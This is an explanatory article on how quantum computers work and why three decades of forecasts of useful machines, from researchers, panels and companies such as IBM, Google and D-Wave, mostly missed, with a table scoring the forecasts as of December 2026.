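# Forecasts of practical quantum computing and the gap between demonstrations and useful machines

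## What a quantum computer is and what would make one useful

A quantum computer stores information in the quantum states of physical systems, such as single atoms or tiny superconducting circuits, and computes by manipulating those states. Researchers expect such a machine to need vastly fewer steps than an ordinary (classical) computer for a few kinds of problem, including factoring large numbers and predicting how molecules behave. They expect little or no advantage for most other problems. Small quantum computers already exist, and for thirty years researchers, companies and officials have forecast when larger ones would do useful work. Most of the forecast dates that have passed did not bring the promised machine, although laboratories kept reporting real advances. Understanding this gap requires knowing roughly how the machines operate and what people mean when they say that one works.

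### Qubits, gates and measurement

A classical computer works with bits, each of which is 0 or 1. A quantum computer works with qubits, which are physical systems that can be in state 0, state 1, or a combination of both. Two numbers called amplitudes describe the combination, one for 0 and one for 1. The further an amplitude is from zero, the more likely the matching result is when someone reads the qubit. Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative, so they can cancel each other out.

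A group of qubits has an amplitude for every possible string of 0s and 1s. Two qubits have four amplitudes, ten have 1,024, and fifty have more than a quadrillion. Qubits are entangled when their states depend on one another so closely that none can be fully described on its own. A gate is a basic operation, usually on one or two qubits, that changes the amplitudes in a known way, and a quantum program is a sequence of gates. Measuring the qubits at the end turns each one into a 0 or 1. Each run gives one string, with a probability set by its amplitude, and the amplitudes are lost.

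Fifty qubits carry a quadrillion amplitudes, but measuring them can reliably extract only about fifty classical bits. *The vast world of quantum advantage* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) attributes this limit to a theorem known as Holevo's bound. Popular accounts often describe the machine as trying a quadrillion answers at once, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Quantum Computing So Hard to Explain?*, calls the "fundamental misstep" from which the other misunderstandings follow. Measuring an equal combination of all possible answers gives one of them at random, and a person could pick a random answer without a computer.

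Quantum algorithms get their speed from cancellation, which a single qubit can demonstrate. The Hadamard gate, a standard operation, turns a 0 into an equal combination of 0 and 1. It also turns a 1 into an equal combination, but with a minus sign on the amplitude for 1. Applying the gate once to a 0 and then measuring gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. Applying it twice without measuring in between always gives 0, because the two routes to 1 have opposite signs and cancel, while the two routes to 0 add up. Tossing an ordinary coin a second time leaves the result just as random.

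The designer of a quantum algorithm has to arrange the same effect across an enormous number of routes, so that those leading to wrong answers cancel, without knowing the right answer beforehand. Some problems have a mathematical structure that allows this. For problems without such structure, the general method is Grover's algorithm, which searches a million possibilities in about a thousand steps. This gain is real but limited, and the physicist John Preskill (2021), in *Quantum computing 40 years later*, does not expect quantum computers to find exact solutions to the hardest optimisation problems efficiently. Where there is an advantage, it grows with the size of the problem, so no single number describes how much faster a quantum computer is. On small problems it is slower and more expensive.

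### Decoherence, and two kinds of machine

Decoherence is the loss of the quantum state to the surroundings. Any stray field or warm object that picks up information about a qubit affects it as a measurement would. If that happens between the two Hadamard gates, the cancellation fails. The output, which should always be 0, is then 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a wrong result carries no sign of the error.

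Engineers cool and isolate qubits to slow decoherence, but so far the qubits keep their state only briefly. Superconducting qubits, electronic circuits held about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero, keep their state for tens of microseconds, according to Scientific American's *Quantum computing is reaching its make-or-break moment* (2026). Trapped atoms and ions keep theirs for milliseconds, but their gates are slower, so both types perform roughly the same number of operations before losing it.

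The usual measure of hardware quality is the gate error rate, the probability that one basic operation goes wrong. *Timelines*, a chapter of an online introduction to the field, puts it at between 0.1 and 1 percent on hardware from about 2024. It gives the rule of thumb that a machine with one error in a thousand gates can run about a thousand gates before its output becomes useless. A serious computation can take billions of gates. Reaching one error in a thousand took decades of engineering, and the chapter reasonably concludes that better hardware alone probably cannot close the remaining gap.

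Error correction is the proposed way to make qubits reliable enough for useful computation. It spreads the information of one qubit over many, so that the machine can detect and undo a fault in any of them during the computation. The qubits in the hardware are called physical qubits, and the more reliable qubit that a group of them encodes is called a logical qubit. A machine with a million physical qubits in groups of a hundred would have 10,000 logical qubits. Scientific American gives the usual range as 100 to 1,000 physical qubits for each logical qubit, but also reports a recent proposal that would need only about five. All such schemes depend on a threshold, a physical error rate below which adding qubits makes the logical qubit more reliable. Above it, the added qubits introduce more errors than the scheme corrects.

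A fault-tolerant quantum computer corrects errors well enough to run computations of any required length. A noisy intermediate-scale quantum (NISQ) machine has tens to thousands of qubits and runs without full error correction. In 2021 Preskill knew of no convincing argument that about 100 qubits running for fewer than 100 time steps could solve a practical problem. The hardware has since improved. Babbush, King and colleagues (2025), in *The Grand Challenge of Quantum Applications*, a perspective from Google's quantum group, reported that several types of hardware were below the error-correction threshold and that experimentalists believed existing technology could scale to at least hundreds of logical qubits.

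### Where the two main hopes came from

The older hope is to simulate nature. The physicist Richard Feynman set it out in a May 1981 talk, published as *Simulating Physics with Computers* (1982). He wanted the size of the computer to grow only in proportion to the system it simulates. An ordinary computer can't do this for quantum systems, because it has to store a number for every possible arrangement of all the particles together, and the number of arrangements grows exponentially with the number of particles. Feynman suggested, as "a side-remark", building the computer from quantum parts instead. Forty years later, Preskill still rated simulation the use most likely to have a broad effect on the world, through chemistry for drugs, fertiliser and energy storage. The hope remains unproved, however. Alaina Green, a physicist at the University of Maryland, told Scientific American that provable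 statements about simulation are harder to make, "but we think it should be true."

The other use people hope for, or fear, is code-breaking. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch asked whether quantum computers might also be better at problems unrelated to physics, and by the early 1990s computer scientists had devised a few artificial examples. One of these, from Daniel Simon, had no obvious application, but it led Peter Shor in 1994 to a fast quantum method for factoring large numbers. Much of the encryption on the internet is safe only because factoring takes classical computers so long. Shor recalls in *The Early Days of Quantum Computation* (2022) giving a last-minute talk on the algorithm in early May, and by August the US standards agency NIST had convened a conference because of it. The physicist Rolf Landauer was already objecting that errors would ruin any such computation, which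 is why Shor and others went on to invent error correction. Shor's algorithm remains the best evidence that a large quantum computer would be worth having, since cryptographers with strong incentives to find a fast classical method have looked for decades without success. Their failure doesn't prove that no such method exists, and few other quantum algorithms have comparable evidence behind them.

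### Five claims

Aaronson complains in a 2026 blog post, *Before we start on quantum*, that people want to know whether quantum computing is "real or not real", or when to expect "Q-Day", the supposed single day when all encryption fails. Neither question has a good answer, because "it works" can mean at least five things.

The most modest claim is that a device works: its qubits hold their states and its gates do what they should, at a stated error rate. Suppose a start-up announces a chip with 300 qubits and a gate error rate of 0.2 percent. Even if both figures are accurate, the chip can run only about 500 gates by the rule of thumb above, or fewer than two per qubit, and the announcement gives no reason to think that it can solve anything.

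Another claim is that error correction works. Suppose a laboratory encodes one logical qubit in 50 physical qubits, then in 100, and finds that the larger version fails half as often. That is good evidence that the hardware's error rate is below the threshold. But the logical qubit has only stored its state, and a useful program would need hundreds or thousands of logical qubits computing together.

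Quantum advantage, or quantum supremacy in older usage, is the claim that a quantum computer has done a task no classical computer can do in practice, whether or not the result is useful. For example, a quantum computer might take five minutes to produce random strings of 0s and 1s with a certain statistical pattern, when the best supercomputer would need centuries. That would count as an advantage even if nobody needed the strings. Error correction isn't required either. Google's 53-qubit Sycamore chip, the subject of a well-known claim in 2019, produced the correct output about once in 500 runs, and Google repeated the runs millions of times to compensate. An advantage claim depends on the best classical method known so far, so it fails if someone later finds one that does as well. Huang and colleagues call such cases "pseudo-advantage". The field hasn't settled on a definition of quantum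 advantage, and *A framework for quantum advantage* (Lanes, Beji and colleagues, 2025), written largely from IBM, called for one that the whole field could accept.

A stronger claim is that a quantum computer is useful, meaning that it solves a problem someone wanted solved, better or more cheaply than any classical method. Suppose a chemical company needs to know how strongly a molecule binds to a catalyst, the classical methods disagree, and a quantum computer gives a figure that an experiment then confirms. Huang and colleagues apply a good test, which is that the user should not care whether the technology is quantum. *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing* (Sevilla and Riedel, 2020) likewise reserves "practical demonstration" for problems that matter independently of quantum computing. Babbush and colleagues add that someone must be able to check the quality of the answer. If a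 fake output would serve the user equally well and nobody could tell, producing the fake would be easier than building the computer. This condition rules out the random strings. In December 2025, Babbush and colleagues judged that no application had yet conclusively shown an advantage on hardware for a problem of real-world consequence.

The last claim is that the machine is worth its cost. If the binding figure took $50 million of machine time and the improved catalyst earned $2 million, the quantum computer was useful but the company lost money on it. If the same figure cost $200,000, the machine was worth its cost. DARPA, the US defence research agency, uses this standard in a programme that evaluates quantum computing companies. It defines a "utility-scale" machine as one whose computational value exceeds its cost. That value depends on the user, since an intelligence service might pay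 more to break one encryption key than any commercial user would.

### The gap, and what a forecast has to name

A demonstration can show a working device, working error correction or quantum advantage, but a useful machine must also solve a problem people want solved and repay its cost. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) gives a rough measure of this gap by counting the operations a machine must perform. Recent random sampling experiments used some thousands of operations. Narrow uses, such as generating random numbers that a client can certify, plausibly begin at a million. For broad practical advantage in chemistry, materials or cryptography, the plan puts the requirement at a billion to a trillion, so even the low end is more than a hundred thousand times the number used in the sampling experiments.

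A forecast can be scored only if it is clear what is being predicted. Suppose someone predicts that "quantum computers will arrive by 2030", and in 2030 a machine outperforms every supercomputer at a sampling task but has no paying users. The forecaster could call the prediction correct and a critic could call it wrong, because "arrive" could refer to either the demonstration or commercial use.

In July 2026, IBM (2026) announced a quantum advantage. Its criteria were that the computation be beyond the leading classical simulation methods and that there be grounds for trusting the result. Neither criterion requires the computation to be useful. But according to the summary of *IBM scientists claim they've achieved 'quantum advantage'*, a Live Science report published a day later (Greene, 2026), IBM's machine had outpaced classical ones in "useful computations". In November, Vellante (2026)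 wrote in *IBM Quantum and the race to make scientific advantage useful to industry* that IBM was generally accepted to have met its goal of advantage by 2026, and reported that it had a separate target of "industry impact" by 2028. Someone who had predicted useful quantum computing by 2026 could therefore claim to be right by Live Science's wording but would be wrong by IBM's schedule.

DARPA's forecast is better defined. The agency thinks it more likely than not that by 2033 some company will be "able to create" an industrially useful quantum computer, meaning one whose value exceeds its cost. Anyone scoring the forecast in 2033 will still have to decide whose estimate of value counts and whether "able to create" requires a finished machine.

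## Forecasts from 1996 to 2026 and what happened

For most of the 1990s, physicists argued about whether a quantum computer could exist, and few gave dates. In *Physics Today* in 1996, Serge Haroche and Jean-Michel Raimond asked whether quantum computing was a dream or a nightmare, and they expected decoherence to ruin any large machine. Error correction gave optimists a response to this objection, and in the early 2000s researchers and government panels began to forecast dates.

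### Physicists and official panels

*Dreams versus Reality* (Doering, Caves and colleagues, 2003) transcribes a debate on quantum computing held in Santa Fe on 4 June 2003, with four researchers for and four against. The first speaker, Carlton Caves of the University of New Mexico, said the arrival date depended on which machine people meant. He gave 10 to 15 years for a rudimentary but scalable device that could factor the number 15; 20 to 30 years for a useful simulator of quantum systems; and 50 years for a general-purpose machine that could factor interestingly large numbers.

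Caves also told the audience how to interpret physicists' forecasts. He said a forecast of one year is a reliable guess, and the work will probably take two to five. According to him, ten years means the physicist has some idea how to proceed and hopes the funders will have forgotten by then, and more than thirty means somebody held a gun to the physicist's head. By this scale, his own date for the general-purpose machine meant very little, which was presumably part of the joke. The organisers also warned that the speakers were arguing to make the debate lively and might not believe everything they said. Caves reconstructed the passage with the figures afterwards because the recording was unclear.

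Caves's range for the small scalable device ended in 2018. Howard Brandt, on the same team, said that evening that an experiment had already factored 15, so whether the forecast came true depends on what "scalable" means. If it means that logical qubits become more reliable as the device grows, the first such device was Google's Willow chip, which Quartz dates to December 2024, six years after Caves's range ended. The range for the useful simulator is 2023 to 2033, so that forecast can still come true.

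Julio Gea-Banacloche of the University of Arkansas sided with the sceptics, although he said he was more optimistic than Caves. He did not think anyone would ever see the million-qubit factoring machine. His reason was economic, since the machine would take 20 or 30 years to build, its only strategic purpose was to break certain codes, and by then people would have switched to other codes. Only building the machine could prove him wrong, and no one has done so yet.

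Gea-Banacloche's smaller forecasts are easier to check. He thought a 100-qubit simulator would be a big accomplishment but possible in 10 or 15 years, or by 2018 at the latest. IBM's first general-purpose chip of that size came in 2021. He also granted that researchers might reach 50 to 100 qubits five to ten years after a demonstration of about five. Google's 53-qubit result came in 2019. That makes the forecast too optimistic if counted from 2003, when Daniel Lidar of the University of Toronto cited experiments that entangled four qubits, and too cautious if counted from 2016, when IBM put a five-qubit processor online. It is unclear which starting point Gea-Banacloche meant.

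Growing qubit counts brought less than people expected, partly because the number of qubits thought necessary grew far more than the number on chips. In the same debate, Lidar said a quantum computer would need about 100 qubits to be definitely useful, or at least 15 times as many with error correction. By that estimate, a useful simulator would have seemed nearly due when IBM's largest chip passed 1,000 qubits in 2023. But *Timelines* gives just under a million physical qubits for simulating a simple model of a magnet, and about four million for the molecule at the center of the enzyme that bacteria use to make ammonia.

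Caves also sat on the 18-member panel that wrote *A Quantum Information Science and Technology Roadmap* (2004), a timetable for ARDA, an agency that funded research for US intelligence. It updated a version from December 2002. The panel's goal for 2007 was for researchers to encode one logical qubit in several physical ones, correct its errors repeatedly, and transfer its state to another set of qubits, which would take about ten physical qubits. The goal for 2012 was a concatenated code, in which one layer of error correction protects another. That would take about 50 physical qubits, enough for several logical qubits to run a small algorithm, and would come close to the limit of what classical computers could simulate.

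The panel described its goal for 2012 as "a desired outcome, not a prediction". But elsewhere in the same document it wrote that it was "realistic to predict" that small-scale fault-tolerant computing could arrive within a decade, so it is fair to score the goals as forecasts. Most comments the panel received were that the goals were ambitious yet attainable. In 2004 the panel discussed whether a faster timetable was possible, but decided against one because it would have meant betting on a single type of hardware too early.

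Researchers missed both dates by a wide margin. General-purpose devices with tens of qubits became available only in 2017, according to the US National Academies' report *Quantum Computing* (2019). In mid-2018 the report's committee still listed a logical qubit with a much lower error rate as a future milestone. The panel had hoped that a logical qubit would outlast its parts by 2007. A 50-qubit machine at the edge of classical simulation arrived in 2019, but it lacked the error correction that was the point of the 2012 goal.

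European researchers made a similar case for public money in 2016. Their Quantum Manifesto, which led to a billion-euro EU programme, forecast that special-purpose machines with more than 100 qubits would solve problems in chemistry and materials within five to ten years. It put general-purpose machines that outperform classical ones more than ten years away. The five-to-ten-year period ended in 2026, and as of December 2025 Babbush and colleagues had found no conclusive case of a special-purpose machine solving such problems.

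The National Academies committee considered it "highly unexpected" that anyone would build a machine able to break RSA-2048, a common encryption standard, within the next decade, and it declined to predict when a scalable quantum computer would be built. It reasoned that forecasters can extrapolate when a product is not too many orders of magnitude away from existing devices, but breaking even a 1,024-bit key would take a machine more than 100,000 times larger than those of 2018, with error rates about 100 times lower. The committee instead proposed tracking progress by the number of physical qubits at a constant error rate, and later by the number of logical qubits.

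Two of this committee's statements have held up less well. It thought that a useful application might arrive before anyone demonstrated quantum advantage, but the demonstration came first. It also called it essential for noisy machines to have commercial applications by the early 2020s, so that revenue could pay for better hardware, as it had in the chip industry. The applications did not appear, but funding continued. Scientific American reports $1.2 billion from venture capitalists in 2023, and The Quantum Insider's *Google Executive Says Quantum Applications Could Arrive in Five Years* (2025) describes venture funding and government spending as growing. Investors have been paying for machines they expect, so forecasts of those machines matter more than the committee assumed.

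### D-Wave's two years

On 13 February 2007 D-Wave, a Canadian start-up, showed a 16-qubit machine called Orion at the Computer History Museum in California. Orion used an approach now usually called quantum annealing rather than running sequences of gates. In quantum annealing, the qubits settle towards a low-energy state that represents a good answer to an optimisation problem. At the demonstration Orion searched for a molecule, worked out a wedding seating plan and solved a sudoku.

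According to HPCwire (2007), D-Wave planned a 32-qubit system by the end of that year, a commercial 512-qubit machine in mid-2008 and 1,024 qubits by the end of 2008. The Register's *D-Wave qubits in the era of Quantum Computing* (2007) gave earlier dates for the two larger machines, the first and third quarters of 2008. HPCwire contrasted the plan with the view of many researchers that commercially viable quantum computers were 20 to 50 years away.

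D-Wave's chief technology officer, Geordie Rose, told The Register that the design could reach a dead end at 16 qubits if the qubits turned out to be badly protected from interference. An attendee's account in Aaronson's *The Orion Quantum Computer Anti-Hype FAQ* describes the strategy as scaling up fast and worrying about qubit quality later, the opposite of what university laboratories were doing.

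D-Wave kept developing the design but fell far behind schedule. The machine it brought to market in 2011 had 128 qubits, as The Quantum Insider's *D-Wave Quantum Computer* (2024) recounts, and the 512-qubit model came later still. By 2017 its annealers had about 2,000 qubits, far above the original target. Physics World reported that, by D-Wave's own account, Orion took about 100 times longer than the best classical algorithm running on one of the firm's PCs. Rose expected the larger chips to catch up. D-Wave now pairs hardware of about 5,000 qubits with classical computers, and *Timelines* cites comparisons ranging from "much worse" to "very competitive". It remains unclear how much the quantum part contributes, and almost twenty years after the forecast, it is still disputed whether the extra qubits have made the machine competitive.

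### Google's five years

The best-known forecast in the field is *Commercialize Quantum Technologies in Five Years*, which Mohseni, Read and colleagues (2017) at Google's quantum laboratory published in *Nature* that March. The text is much more guarded than the title. In its opening, which the investment blog Climateer Investing (2017) reposted, the Google researchers put an error-corrected machine "at least a decade away" and admitted that nobody had proved that imperfect machines could solve practical problems fast enough. They claimed only that "short-term returns are possible" from small devices that would emerge within five years. They argued by analogy with neural networks, which succeeded in practice before anyone had a theory of why they should.

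The article's forecasts had mixed results. The researchers expected that within a few years quantum systems might do certain tasks much faster than conventional computers, and two years later Google announced such a result, although IBM disputed the size of the speedup. The small devices it predicted also emerged. The researchers expected commercial value to come from simulation, optimisation and sampling, but according to *Timelines*, most experts around 2024 agreed that nobody had yet found a practical use for noisy machines. The error-corrected machine has not appeared yet either, though the researchers expected it to take at least a decade, which ends in 2027.

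A month later, Chen summarised the forecast in the American Physical Society's newspaper without its qualifications, as a prediction that industry would commercialise small, specialised quantum computers in five years. That version is close to the title, and people have held it against Google since.

Google repeated its forecast in February 2025, when Hartmut Neven, who heads the laboratory and was an author of the 2017 article, said that commercial applications would arrive within five years, according to The Quantum Insider's *Google Quantum AI Head Sees Commercial Quantum Within Five Years* (2025). A month later his colleague Julian Kelly gave about the same figure. In the eight years between the two forecasts, the predicted date moved from 2022 to 2030. There is more reason to take the newer forecast seriously, because by 2025 Google had a chip on which error correction worked, but the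 predicted applications, in materials, medicine and energy, are much the same.

Another forecast about Google was more accurate. While the company was preparing to demonstrate quantum advantage, MIT Technology Review's *Google’s Quantum Dream May Be Just Around the Corner* reported that several scientists familiar with the work thought a 50-qubit chip able to beat supercomputers at one kind of calculation could be ready "by as soon as the end of 2017". Google announced its demonstration in October 2019. The forecast was for about a year and the wait was about three, which fits the pattern Caves had described.

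### IBM's chips and IBM's million

In September 2020, IBM announced both the forecasts with the best record of being met and one of the most prominent forecasts later abandoned. Its list of future chips included 127 qubits in 2021, 433 in 2022 and 1,121 in 2023 (Fortune, 2020), and IBM built all three on schedule. IBM's *Development & Innovation Roadmap* (2024) cites the last of these, a 1,000-qubit chip in three years, as the plan's achievement. Meeting such specific targets three years running is impressive given the field's history.

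Jay Gambetta, then a vice president at IBM, told TechTarget that the 1,121-qubit Condor chip would mark "our ability to implement error correction", and Fortune wrote that it could be the company's first truly useful quantum computer for businesses. IBM delivered Condor on time, but it neither implemented error correction nor proved truly useful to businesses. IBM now plans to demonstrate the basic unit of an error-corrected machine, a logical processor joined to a quantum memory, on a later chip called Kookaburra.

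IBM also said in 2020 that it would reach a million qubits by 2030, and Fortune noted that Neven expected Google to do so too. IBM (2020) began its account of the plan with the Moon landing of 1969. In Santa Fe, someone had asked whether it would be harder to build a 10,000-qubit computer or to decide in 1960 to put a man on the Moon within ten years. Caves had answered that the Moon was easier because it was basically engineering, while a quantum computer still needed a huge amount of basic research, and the whole team had nodded. By comparing its plan to the Moon landing, IBM was in effect claiming that this research was over.

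In 2022 DQIndia reported that IBM's revised roadmap included a 4,000-qubit system due in 2025. That date passed without such a system, and IBM's 2020 post now carries a note that the company has changed its plans as it learned more about the engineering. By the time of *Timelines*, the target was 100,000 qubits in 2033. IBM's current roadmap instead sets targets for logical qubits and the number of gates they can run. It schedules Starling, with 200 logical qubits running 100 million gates, for 2029, and Blue Jay, with 2,000 logical qubits running a billion gates, for 2033 or later. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported the Starling plan when IBM announced it.

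This promise involves fewer physical qubits, but it is a better one because the number of reliable operations determines whether a program can run. In the neutral-atom plan, broad practical advantage begins at a billion operations. Even if IBM delivers Starling on time, it will reach only a tenth of that number, while Blue Jay would just match it.

Quartz reports that in November 2025 IBM was aiming for quantum advantage by the end of 2026. In July 2026 IBM announced that it had achieved it, so by its own criteria it met the forecast five months early.

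### Start-ups, consultants and a withdrawal

PsiQuantum, a start-up that builds its qubits from particles of light and had raised over a billion dollars, forecast a million qubits by 2025. In 2024, according to *Timelines*, it moved the date to 2027 without having publicly presented a product. Its competitors have aimed for fewer but better qubits. IonQ, which uses trapped charged atoms, aims for 1,024 "algorithmic qubits" by 2028. This is its own measure, which requires enough accuracy to run reasonably long programs as well as enough qubits. Quantinuum, which uses similar hardware, expects about 100 logical qubits in 2027 and hundreds in 2029.

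Consultants mostly forecast the market. In 2018 the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) published a report that it described as a guide to the next five to ten years. According to Quartz, the report concluded that the full impact of quantum computing was probably more than a decade away, with some disruption sooner. In a later talk covered by Physics World, BCG partner Matt Langione discussed what early machines might do in three to five years and how the market would develop over twenty. In 2024 BCG conceded that its 2021 assumptions about near-term value from noisy machines "have proved optimistic and must be revised". It still projected $450 billion to $850 billion of value by 2040 and said the near-term obstacles did not threaten the long-term market. BCG therefore corrected only the part of its forecast that events had tested. The long-term part could still prove right, because error-corrected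 machines could succeed where noisy ones failed, but the miss should also have lowered BCG's confidence in its method.

The consultancy McKinsey estimated in 2020 that 5,000 quantum computers would be operating by 2030. It added that hardware and software for the hardest problems might not exist until 2035 or later, so a customer could not judge from the estimate of 5,000 whether any of the machines would be useful.

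In September 2026 the Japanese technology firm NEC abandoned its plan to develop a quantum computer, according to *Practical quantum computers are over a decade away, says NEC* (Cooter, 2026), which cites the Japanese newspaper The Mainichi. Sources at the company said that a practical machine would take at least a decade and would be hard to make money from. Three years earlier NEC had talked of speeding up its investment. It will continue with research, and The Mainichi also reported that it had fallen behind its rivals Fujitsu and Hitachi. A company that drops out while behind its rivals has a reason to say that practical machines are far off, so NEC's date is weak evidence about the technology, just as a start-up's early date is. Still, unlike most forecasters, NEC gave something up by acting on its forecast.

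Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said at the start of 2025 that practical quantum computing was at least 20 years away. In 2026, William Oliver, an MIT professor who co-founded a quantum start-up that Google has since bought, gave Scientific American about the same figure for larger-scale machines. Oliver's estimate is harder to dismiss as self-interest, since people with a stake in a start-up usually gain from predicting that the technology will arrive soon.

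### The forecasts in order

The outcomes are as of December 2026. "Open" means that the deadline has not yet passed.

| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Deadline | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlton Caves, 2003 | Small scalable device that factors 15, in 10–15 years | 2013–2018 | Late: first chip below the error-correction threshold in 2024 | Doering and colleagues |
| Carlton Caves, 2003 | Useful simulator in 20–30 years; general-purpose machine in 50 | 2023–2033; 2053 | Open | Doering and colleagues |
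| Julio Gea-Banacloche, 2003 | 100-qubit simulator possible in 10–15 years | 2013–2018 | Late: 127-qubit chip in 2021 | Doering and colleagues |
| Julio Gea-Banacloche, 2003 | Million-qubit factoring machine will never appear | None | Not contradicted | Doering and colleagues |
| US expert panel, 2002–2004 | Logical qubit with repeated error correction | 2007 | Missed: lower-error logical qubit still ahead in 2018 | ARDA |
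| US expert panel, 2002–2004 | Concatenated code on about 50 qubits | 2012 | Missed: 53 qubits in 2019, without error correction | ARDA |
| D-Wave, 2007 | 512 qubits, then 1,024 | 2008 | Missed: 128 in 2011, about 2,000 by 2017 | HPCwire |
| Many researchers, as of 2007 | No commercial viability for 20–50 years | 2027–2057 | Not contradicted | HPCwire |
| Scientists familiar with Google's work, 2016 | 50-qubit chip that beats supercomputers at one task | End of 2017 at the earliest | Google result in October 2019 | MIT Technology Review |
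| Google researchers, 2017 | Short-term returns possible from small noisy devices | 2022 | Devices arrived; no proven practical use | Mohseni and colleagues |
| Google researchers, 2017 | Error-corrected machine at least a decade away | 2027 or later | Not contradicted | Climateer Investing |
| National Academies, 2018 | Breaking RSA-2048 within a decade "highly unexpected" | 2028 | Not contradicted | National Academies |
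| BCG, 2018 | Full impact probably more than a decade away | After 2028 | Not contradicted | Quartz |
| IBM, 2020 | Chips of 127, 433 and 1,121 qubits | 2021, 2022, 2023 | Met | Fortune |
| IBM, 2020 | A million qubits | 2030 | Replaced by a later and smaller target | Fortune |
| Hartmut Neven, 2020 | A million qubits at Google | 2030 | Open | Fortune |
| McKinsey, 2020 | 5,000 quantum computers in operation | 2030 | Open | Quartz |
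| BCG, 2021 | Near-term value from noisy machines | A few years | Missed; BCG conceded in 2024 | *Timelines* |
| IBM, 2022 | 4,000-qubit system | 2025 | Missed; dropped from the roadmap | DQIndia |
| PsiQuantum, before 2024 | A million qubits | 2025, then 2027 | First date missed; second open | *Timelines* |
| Jensen Huang, 2025 | Practical machines at least 20 years away | 2045 or later | Open | The Quantum Insider |
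| Hartmut Neven, 2025 | Commercial applications within five years | 2030 | Open | The Quantum Insider |
| IBM, 2025 | Quantum advantage | End of 2026 | Announced in July 2026, on IBM's criteria | Quartz |
| IBM, 2025 | 200 logical qubits, then 2,000 | 2029; 2033 or later | Open | IBM |
| Quantinuum, by 2024 | About 100 logical qubits | 2027 | Open | *Timelines* |
| IonQ, by 2024 | 1,024 algorithmic qubits | 2028 | Open | *Timelines* |
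| NEC, 2026 | Practical machine at least a decade away | 2036 or later | Open | Cooter |

### What went wrong, and for whom

The size of a forecast's error depended more on what it predicted than on anything else. IBM forecast that it would build working chips of given sizes, and it met three of these targets in a row. Forecasts of quantum advantage came true at most a few years late, and IBM's came true on time. Forecasts about error correction ran six years late for Caves and more than a decade late for the ARDA panel. All the forecasts of a useful machine that have come due have failed.

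The forecasts fall in this order because a company that promises a 433-qubit chip controls most of what decides the outcome. If the chip proves difficult, the company can accept worse qubits to reach the number. Nobody controls whether a useful machine appears, because that also depends on finding a suitable problem and a quantum algorithm for it, and on classical programmers failing to solve the same problem more cheaply. This is why D-Wave reached the qubit count it forecast but not the speed.

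The effect of the time horizon is less clear. IBM succeeded at one to three years and D-Wave failed at one to two, probably because IBM planned smaller increases from what it already had. IBM multiplied its number of qubits by two to four each year, while D-Wave proposed to go from 16 to 1,024 in under two years. The ARDA panel, Google and BCG forecast five to ten years ahead, and all got the most important part wrong. Forecasts of 20 years or more can't be judged yet because their dates haven't arrived. Oliver's and Jensen Huang's may turn out as wrong as the rest, either too early or too late.

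The most extravagant numbers in the table come from companies, which have investors to persuade. But the ARDA panel, made up of leading researchers, missed its dates by more than Google's researchers missed theirs. The panel was also predicting distant machines that nobody was selling, unlike the companies. There are too few forecasts to tell whether companies exaggerate more than academics, because the effect of who made a forecast can't be separated from the effects of what it predicted and how far ahead. The National Academies committee did well partly by refusing to make a prediction. So did the physicist Alaina Green, who told Scientific American that she was unwilling to make one and would be surprised to find a physicist who would.

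Quartz argues that the long run of "a decade away" forecasts is ending because the remaining work is engineering, with quantum processors now installed beside ordinary supercomputers. The argument has some merit. In 2003 Caves thought that even Manhattan Project funding wouldn't speed things up much, because nobody yet knew which physical system was best, and no chip ran below the error-correction threshold until 2024. Forecasts made now need fewer assumptions because error correction has been shown to work. Installing a processor in a data centre, however, shows only that it can be connected to other machines. IBM had also begun to treat the problem as engineering before it set the dates it later abandoned.

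Any list like this one is a biased sample of what people predicted. Journalists and critics remember bold dates that failed, especially those in headlines, but rarely return to a cautious paper that correctly expected slightly better gates the following year. Companies tend to recall the targets they hit. Forecasters who declined to name a year can't be scored. The share of misses in the table is therefore a poor measure of how often experts in the field are wrong, and a complete record would almost certainly contain many more correct forecasts, most of them unremarkable.

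The bias affects the finding about useful machines much less. If no quantum computer had conclusively solved a practical problem better than classical methods by the end of 2025, then every forecast that one would do so by then was wrong, including the forgotten ones. For the same reason, every forecast of "not yet" was right, and making one took no skill. Someone who had said "not within five years" every year since 1996 would have been right on every forecast that has come due, but would have no warning of when that forecast would stop being true.

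## Noise, error correction and the argument that it could never work

In the mid-1990s several physicists argued that noise would always prevent long quantum computations. They were right about machines without error correction, and their reasoning still explains why adding qubits to a small working device does not by itself make it useful. Error correction answered their objection, but its overhead rises so steeply with the hardware's error rate that a modest difference in that rate can determine whether a machine is practical to build.

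### The case against long computations

Rolf Landauer of IBM objected that a quantum computer is partly an analog machine. An ordinary computer restores a degraded bit to a clean 0 or 1 at every step, so small errors disappear. A qubit can hold any of a continuous range of combinations of 0 and 1, so it has no obvious clean value to return to. If the pulse that flips it is slightly too strong or badly timed, the qubit ends up slightly wrong, and these errors accumulate over a long calculation.

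In *Maintaining coherence in Quantum Computers* (1994), William Unruh calculated how contact with warm surroundings affects a quantum memory. The chance that the memory keeps its state falls exponentially with the number of qubits. Beyond a certain time, which depends on the temperature, isolating the qubits better helps very little. He put that time at about a billionth of a second at one degree above absolute zero. Factoring a 1,000-bit number would take at least a million steps, so to finish in time the machine would have to run at the frequency of light. Unruh also considered repeating the computation until one run happens to stay coherent, but the number of runs needed grows exponentially too, which removes the quantum advantage.

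In August 1996 Haroche and Raimond, who experimented with single atoms in Paris, reduced the problem to one ratio, R, the time a qubit keeps its state divided by the time a gate takes. To have a reasonable chance of succeeding, a computation needs an R about as large as the number of qubits multiplied by the number of gates. Factoring a four-bit number, 15 at most, would take some 20,000 gates on 20 qubits, so R would have to exceed 400,000, which they thought very optimistic for the best equipment of the day. For a 400-bit number, R would have to reach 400 billion. The newest ion-trap gate took a tenth of a millisecond, so every qubit in that computation would have to hold its state for about a year.

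They did not think faster gates would make quantum computing workable. The laser that drives an ion-trap gate also disturbs the ion, so a stronger laser shortens both the gate time and the coherence time, and R for such gates could not go far above three million. Martin Plenio and Peter Knight had found the same link between the two times in *Realistic lower bounds for the factorization time of large numbers* (1995). Shor and three colleagues showed in *Quantum Computers, Factoring, and Decoherence* (1995) how decoherence limits the size of the number a machine can factor.

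All of this is about machines that don't correct their errors, and it still holds for them. Adding qubits does not help, because if one gate in a thousand fails, the output of a 10,000-qubit chip becomes useless before most of its qubits have been through a single gate.

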